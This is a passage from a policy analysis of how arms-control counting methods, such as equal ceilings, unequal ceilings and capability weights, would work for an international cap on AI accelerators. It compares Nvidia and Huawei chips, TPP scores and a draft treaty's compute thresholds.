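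Kristensen asked why the negotiators counted each bomber as one warhead when they could have kept counting it as ten, which would have needed no inspections either. New START also had no sublimit on missile warheads, so a government could use the allowance it saved on bombers to put more warheads on fast ballistic missiles, a practice START I had tried to discourage. A reply in Arms Control Wonk (2010) called this criticism a little unfair, because the treaty's cuts were real, if modest, and two of its three limits applied to missiles, launchers and bombers. The limit on deployed missiles and bombers did stop either side from adding bombers freely, but the figure of 1,550 was a poor guide to how many warheads each side had.

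These limits lapsed when New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic offensive arms for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed on November 19 to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps toward new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

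### Iran's centrifuges and the rule of one type

If every permitted item is the same model, a plain count also measures capability accurately. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers came close to this in its limits on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel or, at much higher enrichment, for bombs. According to the text in the Iran Primer's *The Final Deal*, Iran's main plant, Natanz, was capped at 5,060 machines for ten years, all of which had to be IR-1s, the oldest and weakest model. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the IR-2, IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8 as barred from use, apart from limited research. The limits were meant to ensure that Iran would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb.

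Natanz had over 16,000 centrifuges before the nuclear deal. Iran moved about 10,000 surplus IR-1s and 1,000 of the stronger IR-2m machines into storage under international monitoring, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

Negotiators could measure capability in separative work units (SWU), which count how much enrichment a machine does. An IR-1 centrifuge does about one a year. King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) examines a demand by Iran's supreme leader for a long-term capacity of 190,000 units, nearly 38 times what 5,060 IR-1s can do. In *Separative Work Units (SWU) and a Final Deal with Iran*, the former American officials Eric Edelman and Dennis Ross warned that a deal based on the unit could leave Iran with a latent ability to make weapons. If an advanced machine does five units a year, about 1,000 of them would fill the same allowance as 5,060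 IR-1s. Iran would gain experience with better machines, and a smaller plant would be easier to copy in secret.

The one-type rule avoided this problem only temporarily. It restrained the use of better machines far more than their development. The Bipartisan Policy Center noted that from the eighth year Iran could begin building and storing IR-6 and IR-8 machines, which would give it a "surge capacity" when the first limits ended. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), Iran's own plan would increase the number of advanced machines in years 11 to 13, with apparently no restrictions on them afterward. The later phases were never properly tested, because the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began enriching with advanced machines the following year.

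Iran also accepted the rule in exchange for relief from sanctions, and the other parties froze none of their own equipment. Two rivals who both expect to build better machines would find it much harder to agree on one old model. A country that makes only the weaker model might welcome this, but its rival would have to stop using its best equipment.

### Unequal ceilings and how they drift

A treaty can also avoid weighting each type by giving the side with weaker items a higher ceiling, as the 1972 Interim Agreement did. The ratio between the ceilings then works like a weight fixed at signing.

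If each of A's items is r₀ times as capable as each of B's, negotiators can equalize the two sides' total capability by setting B's ceiling at r₀ times A's. If the gap later changes to r, A's total becomes r/r₀ times B's. In the table, A's ceiling is 1,000 items, B's is 6,750, and each of B's items has a capability of 1. The table uses two gaps between Nvidia and Chinese AI chips, 6.75 and 17.5, which the next section explains, and an invented case in which B catches up.

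| Gap per item | A's total | B's total | A's total divided by B's | The same ratio under equal ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.75 to 1, at signing | 6,750 | 6,750 | 1.0 | 6.75 |
| 17.5 to 1, if A pulls ahead | 17,500 | 6,750 | 2.6 | 17.5 |
| 3 to 1, if B catches up | 3,000 | 6,750 | 0.44 | 3.0 |

When the gap grows to 17.5, the ceilings are wrong by a factor of about 2.6. Equal ceilings would be wrong by a factor of 17.5, so even a badly outdated ratio can be much better than none. But an outdated ratio always favors the side that improves its equipment faster, and both sides will know this when they bargain. The higher Soviet ceiling of 1972 looked much less like fair compensation once the Soviet Union had MIRVs of its own.

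The parties could agree to reset the ceilings every few years, but negotiating a new gap between them would reopen the argument about weights that unequal ceilings were supposed to avoid. They could also include a formula in the treaty that changes the ceilings automatically, but that would be capability weighting with one weight for each country.

Unequal ceilings also give each side the same incentives as equal counting does. Each of B's 6,750 items counts as one, so B gains by scrapping its worst items and buying its best ones, as NATO did with tanks.

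Leaders also find it awkward to accept a smaller number or a larger cut than the other side, as the Jackson amendment showed. According to the Arms Control Association, President Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his. Trump called that "a hard thing for me to do", though the American stockpile would still be several times larger than China's after such a cut.

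### Weights that governments have accepted

Governments have agreed on full sets of weights for chemicals and nuclear material rather than weapons. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits gases that damage the ozone layer. Under Article 3, each country multiplies the tons it produces of each gas by that gas's ozone-depleting potential and adds up the results. The potential is the damage done by one kilogram of the gas relative to one kilogram of CFC-11. This is the earlier formula, W = Σ wᵢnᵢ. CFC-12 has a weight of 1.0 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so a country that makes 1,000 tons of the first and 500 tons of the second has a total of 1,400. It can reduce this total by 100 by making 100 tons less of CFC-12 or 125 tons less of CFC-113, whichever is cheaper.

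The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a similar unit, the effective kilogram, to help decide how often to inspect nuclear facilities. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, inspectors multiply the mass by the square of the enrichment. A ton of reactor fuel at 4% is therefore 1,000 × 0.04² = 1.6 effective kilograms, and a ton of uranium at 90% is 810. The second ton contains 22.5 times as much of the useful isotope, uranium-235, but counts about 500 times as much. Inspectors can measure the enrichment, but the decision to square it is a judgment about how much closer highly enriched uranium is to a bomb.

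Both sets of weights depend on facts that outsiders can check without learning many secrets. A kilogram of CFC-12 does the same damage whichever country releases it, and engineers cannot make it more potent. Any competent laboratory can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample.

Separative work is also a physical quantity, but a centrifuge's output depends on its design and on how well it runs. A proposal for limiting research on new centrifuges, included in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Iranian Nuclear Program*, warns that a cap on a machine's separative work is hard to define clearly and may involve data that Iran considers sensitive. Negotiators could calculate a centrifuge's theoretical maximum from its rotor's speed and length, but the IR-1 centrifuge performs well below its theoretical maximum.

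The stakes were also lower than in an arms treaty. The Montreal Protocol first required each country to cut production by a percentage of its own 1986 level. A country that made only CFC-113 had to halve its output by the end of the 1990s whatever the gas's weight, because the same weight applied to both the old total and the new one. CFCs and halons, the gases used in fire extinguishers, had separate limits, so a country could not make more of one by making less of the other. Errors in the weights were therefore fairly harmless. The protocol gives halon-1211 a weight of 3, and later scientific assessments put it at around 7, but countries were phasing it out anyway. Effective kilograms do not cap what a country may own, so a poor formula for them leads to too many or too few inspections.

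Throw-weight is a physical quantity too, yet the Soviet Union rejected equal throw-weight for MIRVed missiles in 1974, when it would have had to give up a military advantage. In 1991 it accepted the 3,600-ton limit, which let it keep more throw-weight than the United States had.

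## Counting every AI accelerator as one

Nvidia is the leading American maker of AI accelerators, and Huawei is its main Chinese rival. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce about four times as many accelerators as Huawei, with about 26 times as much total computing power. Under a treaty that counts every accelerator as one, the totals would show only the fourfold gap.

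| Estimated output in 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 3.9 |
| H100-equivalents | 23 million | 0.88 million | 26 |
| H100-equivalents per accelerator | 3.9 | 0.59 | 6.6 |

Equal counting leaves out the last row, which is calculated from the other two. An average Nvidia chip has 6.6 times the computing power of an average Huawei chip. The US Army, by comparison, rated an M1 tank at only 1.31 times the much older M60A1.

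Epoch AI had to infer Huawei's output from its supply of memory, the component it is shortest of. The estimate consists of 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR, which use a slower kind of memory; 430,000 of the older 910C, which use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled; and 320,000 of the 950DT, which use fast memory made mostly in China. The mix is uncertain, but across Epoch AI's range Huawei makes at most 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

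### A limit of one million chips each

Suppose the United States and China each agree to hold at most one million accelerators. American companies fill their allowance with Nvidia's B300 and Chinese companies fill theirs with Huawei's Ascend 950. In 4-bit arithmetic the B300 has a peak speed of 13.5 petaFLOPS and the Ascend 950 has 2. (A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second.)

Multiplying by the bit length gives the B300 a TPP of 13,500 × 4 = 54,000 and the Ascend 950 a TPP of 2,000 × 4 = 8,000. Dividing by the H100's 15,840 gives 3.41 and 0.505 H100-equivalents. (Epoch AI's own totals use 8-bit speeds, which can give a chip a different weight, a problem for the next section.)

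| Cap for each state | American chips | Chinese chips | American H100-equivalents | Chinese H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million chips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.41 million | 0.51 million |
| One million H100-equivalents | 293,000 | 1,980,000 | 1 million | 1 million |

With equal numbers of chips, the United States has 6.75 times as much computing power as China. To match it, China would need 6.75 times as many chips, which would take Huawei more than a year to make at its 2026 rate. Real stocks are more mixed, since American companies also use chips from Google and others, and Chinese companies own Nvidia chips.

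A million chips is not many by current standards, since Nvidia makes that number in about two months and Huawei in about eight. Once its allowance was full, a company could add a new chip only by retiring an old one, and it would retire its weakest, as armies did with their tanks under the CFE Treaty. Nvidia's larger output would still matter, because Nvidia could replace the entire American stock with a new model in a quarter of the time Huawei would need to replace China's.

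Equal counting would also favor chips with large dies, which are the hardest for Chinese factories to make. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the larger it is, the more likely it is to contain a defect. Huawei's Ascend 950 has two compute dies of about 400 square millimeters each, while the older 910C has two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to get more working ones from each wafer, but they make the 950 weaker than the 910C. The 910C can do up to 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, which makes it worth 0.81 H100-equivalents.

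Making more, weaker chips makes sense when nobody limits their number. Under a cap of one million, Huawei would want large dies again, which are expensive to make in a factory with many defects. Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, and calculates that only 12% would work at 800 square millimeters. The same formula gives 35% at 400 square millimeters and 18% at 665. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, already produces dies close to the maximum printable size of about 850 square millimeters.

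### How the limit loosens as chips improve

Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 to 1 in 2027. This implies about 35 petaFLOPS for Rubin, the Nvidia generation after the B300, against 2 for the Ascend 950. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a similar figure, 17 to 1 for late 2027.

Both used Huawei's old schedule, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In September 2025, Huawei announced three new series of Ascend chips over three years, with the Ascend 960 due in the last quarter of 2027. At the company's conference on September 17, 2026, its rotating chairman, Wang Tao, announced earlier dates for the 960. One version, the 960DT, is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and another, the 960PR, in the third, according to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, a Chinese news report.

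The table below compares the chips' planned speeds, as given in ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), with those of Nvidia's chips. The Nvidia figure for 2028 is Epoch AI's median estimate for Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin. The last column gives the combined computing power of the two states if each holds one million of the chips listed.

| Period | Nvidia chip (petaFLOPS, 4-bit) | Huawei chip (petaFLOPS, 4-bit) | Gap per chip | Combined total, million H100-equivalents |
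|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | B300 (13.5) | Ascend 950 (2) | 6.75 | 3.9 |
| 2027, old schedule | Rubin (35) | Ascend 950 (2) | 17.5 | 9.3 |
| Early 2027, new schedule | Rubin (35) | Ascend 960DT (4) | 8.75 | 9.8 |
| Late 2027, new schedule | Rubin (35) | Ascend 960PR (8) | 4.4 | 10.9 |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra (38) | Ascend 970 (14) | 2.7 | 13.1 |

If Huawei keeps to its new dates, the gap of 17.5 to 1 will last only for the months between Rubin's arrival, which Nvidia planned for the second half of 2026, and the 960DT's. By the end of 2027 the gap in 4-bit arithmetic will be smaller than it was in 2026. (Unequal ceilings that gave China 6.75 chips for every American one would by 2028 leave China ahead by 2.5 to 1.)

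There are good reasons to doubt that the gap will shrink this fast. The 960PR's 4-bit speed is double what people expected (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*), but in 8-bit arithmetic it is no faster than the 960DT. It also moves data at only 2.4 terabytes a second, a quarter of the 960DT's rate and about a ninth of Rubin's. Rubin Ultra could be up to twice as fast as Rubin, which would make the 2028 gap 5 to 1, and Nvidia plans to ship a further generation, Feynman, that year. A launch date is also weak evidence of how many chips Huawei will be able to make.

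These doubts affect the last column less. If each state were allowed one million chips, the two together could have 3.4 times as much computing power in 2028 as in 2026 without either adding a chip. Most of the increase comes from Nvidia's move from the B300 to Rubin, so the limit would loosen a great deal even if Huawei missed every date on its schedule. A cap of one million H100-equivalents each would keep the combined limit at two million H100-equivalents throughout.

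Huawei's plans for its largest systems show the same thing on a smaller scale. In 2025 it announced a system of 15,488 Ascend 960s with 60 exaFLOPS. A year later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) gave 120 exaFLOPS for the same number of chips, so a treaty inspector would have counted 15,488 units both times.

### What counts as one chip

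The unit to count is less obvious for AI chips than for tanks. "Chip" can mean either a die or a package, which holds one or more compute dies and their memory. Manufacturers mount packages on cards or boards and install these in racks. A treaty could count dies, packages, cards, boards or racks.

Nvidia has used two of these definitions for the same product. In 2025 it announced its Rubin rack as the NVL144, counting dies. In 2026 it renamed the rack the NVL72, counting packages. If a treaty limited "chips" without defining the word, the United States could halve its declared total by switching from dies to packages in the same way.

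The choice between dies and packages also affects estimates of Chinese production. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked enough memory. At two dies per chip, at least 900,000 dies would have been left over. A treaty that counted packages would leave out this stockpile, which Huawei could turn into accelerators once it had the memory. Counting dies would include the stockpile in China's total before it could be used.

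The table gives the peak 4-bit speed of one unit under three definitions, using 2026 products.

| Unit | Nvidia (petaFLOPS) | Huawei (petaFLOPS) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die | 6.75 | 1 | 6.75 |
| Package | 13.5 | 2 | 6.75 |
| Rack | 972 | 100 | 9.7 |

Counting dies gives the same ratio as counting packages, because the B300 and the Ascend 950 both have two compute dies. Counting racks widens the gap. An Nvidia rack holds 72 B300s, while Huawei spreads 8,192 Ascend 950s over 160 cabinets, 32 of which contain only communications equipment. The gap is larger still with Rubin. Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super* compares Huawei's 160 cabinets, with 16 exaFLOPS, to five Nvidia racks with 18 exaFLOPS, which is 36 times as much per rack. That implies 50 petaFLOPS per Rubin package, but even at the 35 used above, an Nvidia rack would have 25 times the computing power of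 a Huawei cabinet. Racks are the easiest unit for an inspector to count, but also the easiest for a manufacturer to enlarge. Nvidia's Feynman racks may hold 144 packages instead of 72.

Counting packages has a similar problem. TSMC measures them in multiples of the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, which is also the maximum size of a die. Its biggest packages should grow from 5.5 times that area in 2026 to 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. If manufacturers use the extra room in the same proportions as before, the biggest package in 2028 will contain 2.5 times as much silicon as the biggest in 2026 and still count as one.

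Huawei depends on larger packages even more than Nvidia does. It originally planned to quadruple performance from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, but Epoch AI expects the manufacturing process for these chips to fit only about 20% more transistors into a given area. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. A treaty that counted packages would give both companies another reason to make larger ones, as they already plan to do.

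Counting compute dies would avoid this, since a die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimeters. The treaty would have to specify which dies count, because a package also contains stacked memory dies and separate dies for communication. Nvidia's Feynman will reportedly stack one layer of logic on top of another from 2028, and Huawei intends to do the same with its Ascend chips in 2030. Negotiators would have to decide in advance whether two bonded layers count as one die or two. Dies also improve without growing, as manufacturers fit more transistors into the same area.

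Cards are probably the worst choice of unit, because a manufacturer can put two packages on one card. The name of the chip on a card is also an unreliable guide to the card's speed. Huawei quotes 2 petaFLOPS for its Ascend 950PR chip, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, the Atlas 350 card, which uses that chip, delivers 1.56.

Whatever unit the treaty counts, it also needs a lower boundary, like the CFE Treaty's 16.5-ton minimum. Otherwise it would include phones and games consoles, whose processors can run small AI models but which nobody wants to count. If the treaty covered only packages above 0.3 H100-equivalents, an Ascend 950, at 0.505, would count. But if Huawei put each of the chip's two compute dies in a separate package, each package would have about 0.25 and neither would count. The dies would communicate more slowly, but the treaty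 would not limit how many China could have. Lowering the boundary would prevent this particular split, but would also bring in more ordinary processors.

The package is probably the most workable of these units, as long as the treaty also limits how much silicon one package may contain. SALT II needed a similar rule for the volume of missile silos. Such a rule makes the system less simple because it requires measuring chips as well as counting them.

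### The case for counting chips anyway

Defenders of equal counting can point out that an inspector can count the accelerator packages in a rack without running a program or looking at anyone's model, and that the most powerful systems need thousands of accelerators in one place. Outside estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 chips, by the US Commerce Department, to 800,000, by Epoch AI. Inspectors who were allowed into data centers could narrow that range a lot. A weighted total would multiply any error in the count by the weight.

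The argument from secrecy is weaker for chips than it was for tanks. Nvidia and Huawei advertise the peak speeds of their chips, so a treaty could at least start from public numbers.

Equal counting also does better if peak speed is the wrong measure. As the first section showed, a weight that is too high still beats equal counting unless the true ratio is below the weight's square root, which is 2.6 for a weight of 6.75. On tasks limited by memory bandwidth, counting the B300 and the Ascend 950DT equally would be the smaller error, because the B300 moves 8 terabytes a second and the 950DT moves 4, a ratio of 2. But the 950DT makes up only about a fifth of Huawei's 2026 output. The more common 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second, which gives a ratio of 5. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's less mature software to widen the gap in real use.

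The case for counting every chip equally depends more on speed than on accuracy. Two governments could agree on a number of chips while their experts were still arguing over weights, and computing power could grow substantially during the delay. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. Under a cap of one million chips each, the two states together would hold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2028, even after upgrading every chip. Someone who worries about total computing power should prefer that to no limit.

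This is a good argument for a low cap but a weak one for a high cap. With a cap of ten million chips each, the same upgrades would allow 131 million H100-equivalents in 2028, more than Nvidia is likely to make that year. Governments usually find high caps easier to accept, as Ford and Brezhnev did at Vladivostok.

A crude count might also outlast the emergency that justified it, as launcher counting outlasted the Interim Agreement. The state with the better chips would have little reason to give up equal counting later. The parties could reduce this risk by making the cap expire after a year or two unless they had agreed on weights, although one of them would fear losing the cap more than the other would.

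### What each government would gain or lose

Compared with no treaty, a cap on the number of chips would hurt the United States more than China. If the two governments had applied the limit of one million to each country's output in 2026, Nvidia would have had to cut production by 83% and Huawei by 33%. If Nvidia had then made only B300s and Huawei only Ascend 950s, the American lead in new computing power would have fallen from 26:1 to 6.75:1.

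The United States would therefore give up its advantage in numbers and keep its advantage in quality. It would also get a reliable count of Chinese accelerators, which it does not have now. But American companies would bear most of the cuts, and if Huawei's new schedule is realistic, the remaining lead could fall below 3 to 1 by 2028. An American president would have a hard time justifying such an agreement.

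The cap has some appeal for Beijing, which would get equal status on paper, smaller cuts and a smaller American lead. Beijing would probably still refuse. With equal numbers, China could match the United States only by making equally good chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Warsaw Pact could accept equal numbers of somewhat worse tanks because the difference in quality was small, but a state whose accelerators are worth less than a sixth of its rival's is in a much worse position.

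*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. A cap on the number of chips would keep China in second place for as long as American chips were better.

Such a cap would also rule out Huawei's strategy of making up for weaker chips by producing more of them. McGuire thinks this strategy is failing anyway, and estimates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips, it would still produce less than half of Nvidia's computing power in 2027. Chinese officials may be more optimistic, and they would be signing a treaty meant to last well beyond 2027. China also needs more chips now. Shilov reports that Huawei has put off expanding abroad because it cannot meet demand in China.

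American export controls would make the bargain look even worse to China. They keep Chinese factories from buying the machines that make denser chips, and they determine which Nvidia chips Chinese companies may buy. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, or roughly twice that of an Ascend 950. A Chinese company with no limit on numbers can make do with more of the weaker chips, but under a cap it would want every chip to be an H200. Washington could then influence how much computing power China got from each chip the treaty allowed. Beijing would probably demand an end to the controls in return for signing, but the controls are a large part of the reason for the American lead.

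Huawei's new schedule gives China a further reason to wait. If both sides filled a limit of one million chips with their best 2026 models, China would have 15% as much computing power as the United States. With the chips planned for 2028, it would have 37% under the same limit.

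## Weighting AI accelerators by computing power

A weighted limit needs a unit, a formula that converts each chip into that unit, and a rule about which chips to add together. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has all three, although it doesn't use them to limit how much computing power a country may own.

MIRI wants governments to stop companies from building artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) until someone knows how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs and put most AI chips under monitoring.

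*Article II* of the draft scores each chip by its TPP and uses the standard definition of an H100-equivalent, which is 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 15,840. The treaty's controls apply to any cluster whose chips add up to more than 16 H100-equivalents, or 16 × 15,840 = 253,440 TPP. The table shows how many chips of each type a cluster made up only of that type can contain without exceeding the limit, using the peak speeds given earlier.

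| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents | Largest group within the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.41 | 4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 1.00 | 16 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 0.81 | 19 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 0.505 | 31 |

Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a task. An owner therefore can't avoid the rules by dividing a large cluster into small groups in the same building. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building, for example, count as 24 H100-equivalents.

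### Why the line is at 16

The drafters chose 16 mainly because of how long a training run would take. The treaty would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² operations and ban any run above 10²⁴. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If 16 of them run at half that speed, which is optimistic but realistic, they do 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, so an undeclared cluster just within the limit could do some training that should be monitored, but could do banned training only very slowly.

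A much lower line would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but the drafters expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A line at 16 H100s would affect very few hobbyists, since that many chips cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. The drafters accept that the line might have to come down, perhaps to 8.

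The two-year figure depends on the number format. TPP gives a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one, but the draft's training limits count every operation in full. A cluster at the line could do at most 63,360 trillion 4-bit operations a second, and at half that speed it would reach 10²⁴ operations in one year. With 16-bit numbers it would need four years. H100s have no 4-bit mode, but the B300 and the Ascend 950 do, so the line would allow more training if developers learn to train well in 4-bit arithmetic.

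A cluster that crosses the threshold must be in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor what its chips are doing. The draft sets no national quota. A country with 20 million H100-equivalents and a country with one million could both comply if they declared their clusters and did no forbidden training. Errors in the weights therefore do limited damage, much as with the effective kilograms that nuclear inspectors use. If the Ascend 950's weight were doubled, inspectors would have to visit some groups of 16 to 31 chips that they could otherwise ignore, but China would not have to give up any chips.

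The same weights would matter far more in a treaty that capped each country's total. Each government would add up the TPP of all its accelerators, instead of those in one cluster, and divide by 15,840.

### National totals as a ratio

Some Americans already want their government to manage chip exports by comparing countries' total computing power. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) defines this total as a country's stock of AI processors, weighted by how effective each one is. It estimates that the American total is 9 to 12 times the Chinese total, and suggests that Washington aim for a ratio of about 8 or 9 to 1 and allow exports that keep to it. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter rule that would stop exports whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

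Suppose the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million. Moolenaar's rule would then allow no exports. Under an 8-to-1 limit, China could have 2.5 million, so American companies could sell it 500,000 H200s, each with about the computing power of one H100. If the American stock doubles, China's allowance doubles too, so neither rule caps the two countries' combined total.

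The allowance is also very sensitive to mistakes about China's stock. At 8 to 1, the correct number of exports is zero if China has 2.5 million H100-equivalents and one million if it has 1.5 million. An error of 25% in the estimate can therefore eliminate the allowance or double it. Phillips-Robins and Tan write that analysts would have to estimate existing chips, factory capacity, legal imports, smuggling and how long chips last. They also criticize Moolenaar's suggestion of a yearly estimate from the intelligence agencies, because a mistake would affect a year's worth of orders and the chips would stay in use for years afterward.

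These are proposals for American policy, and China has no reason to sign a treaty that fixes its share at a tenth or an eighth of the American share. Still, negotiators could use the same weighted totals with any ratio, including 1 to 1.

### Whether the American limit on H200 sales counts chips or TPP

In January 2026 the United States allowed companies to apply for licenses to sell the H200 and similar chips to China, up to half of what they had sold at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes this limit in two ways. Its introduction refers to shipments of the product, which suggests a count of chips. Its binding text limits the total TPP exported to China to 50% of the total TPP shipped to American customers "for the same advanced computing commodities".

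The rule limits a product's sales in China to half of the same product's sales in the United States, measured in total processing performance (TPP). Using TPP instead of the number of chips makes almost no difference, because every H200 has the same TPP. If Nvidia has sold 1.7 million H200s to American customers, it may sell 850,000 to China under either measure.

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, gives those figures and interprets the limit as half the units of each chip. It uses weights only to combine different products. Adding AMD's MI325X on the same terms brings its estimate to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. The weights would start to matter if officials let a company pool several products under one limit, because the company could then sell more of a weak chip if it sold fewer of a strong one.

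The rule uses weights more directly to decide which chips qualify. A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, so American officials evidently did not think TPP alone was enough to describe a chip.

### Arithmetic and memory bandwidth

The B300 leads the Ascend 950DT by 6.75 to 1 in peak arithmetic speed but only 2 to 1 in memory bandwidth. Which number matters depends on how much arithmetic a task requires for each byte of data that the chip has to fetch. A simple model says that a chip's speed on a task is

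speed = min(P, B × I)

where P is its peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the task needs per byte. The B300 has a P of 13.5 petaFLOPS and a B of 8 terabytes a second. The 950DT has 2 petaFLOPS and 4 terabytes a second.

| Operations per byte | B300 speed (petaFLOPS) | 950DT speed (petaFLOPS) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
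| 1,000 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | 2.0 | 6.75 |

Below 500 operations per byte, both chips spend time waiting for data, and one is twice as fast as the other. Above about 1,700, neither has to wait, and the faster chip's lead grows to 6.75 times. Treaty drafters have to choose one weight, but by this model any value between 2 and 6.75 is right for some kind of work.

When an AI model answers a question, the chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This takes little arithmetic per byte, because the chip has to read much of the model from memory again for each token. McGuire says memory bandwidth often matters more than TPP for running models, while training needs both.

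Measuring by bandwidth makes Huawei look stronger. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could get fast memory only from Chinese factories, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's in arithmetic but 3.2% in bandwidth.

Comparing the chips by cost gives another ratio. Epoch AI assumes that a B300 costs about $40,000 and a 950DT about $20,000, although Huawei has published no firm price. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and the same bandwidth per dollar.

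### Credit for 4-bit arithmetic

Multiplying speed by bit length should keep a chip from gaining credit merely by using smaller numbers. This works for the H100 but not for the B300. The B300 is 50% faster than its predecessor, the B200, in 4-bit arithmetic, but its 8-bit speed is still about 4.5 petaFLOPS. Its TPP is therefore 54,000 if inspectors use the 4-bit speed and about 36,000 if they use the 8-bit speed. The MIRI draft does not specify which to use.

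Under a cap of one million H100-equivalents, the United States could have 293,000 of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, by the 4-bit score or 440,000 by the 8-bit score. China could have 1.98 million Ascend 950s either way, because the 950 has the same TPP in both formats. The United States would therefore benefit from using the 8-bit score. Huawei will also benefit from it once it sells the Ascend 960PR, which is twice as fast as the 960DT at 4-bit but no faster at 8-bit.

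Neither format suits every use. Many companies run finished models in 4-bit arithmetic, but some training and most scientific computing need more precision. A company doing that work would gain nothing from the B300's extra 4-bit speed, but if chips were weighted by that speed, each B300 would use up 50% more of the national allowance than a B200.

TPP can also rank chips in the wrong order for some work. It rates the Ascend 910C at 12,800 and the newer 950 at 8,000, so the 910C counts as 60% stronger. But the 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format that many AI models use, and does at most 800 trillion floating-point operations a second. The 950 does 1,000 trillion at 8 bits or 2,000 trillion at 4 bits. For a company whose models use these formats, the 950 is the faster chip, and a treaty that used TPP would let the company have 1.6 times as many 950s as 910Cs.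 A company that can convert its models to 8-bit integers has less reason to prefer the 950, because the 910C supports that format.

### Rated and measured performance

TPP is a theoretical maximum, and how close a chip gets to it depends heavily on software. For several years the evidence suggested that Huawei's chips fell further short of their ratings than Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*, researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that the 910C ran models 60% as well as an H100, although its TPP is 81% of the H100's. McGuire treats this as a sign that comparisons based on TPP make Huawei's chips look better than they are.

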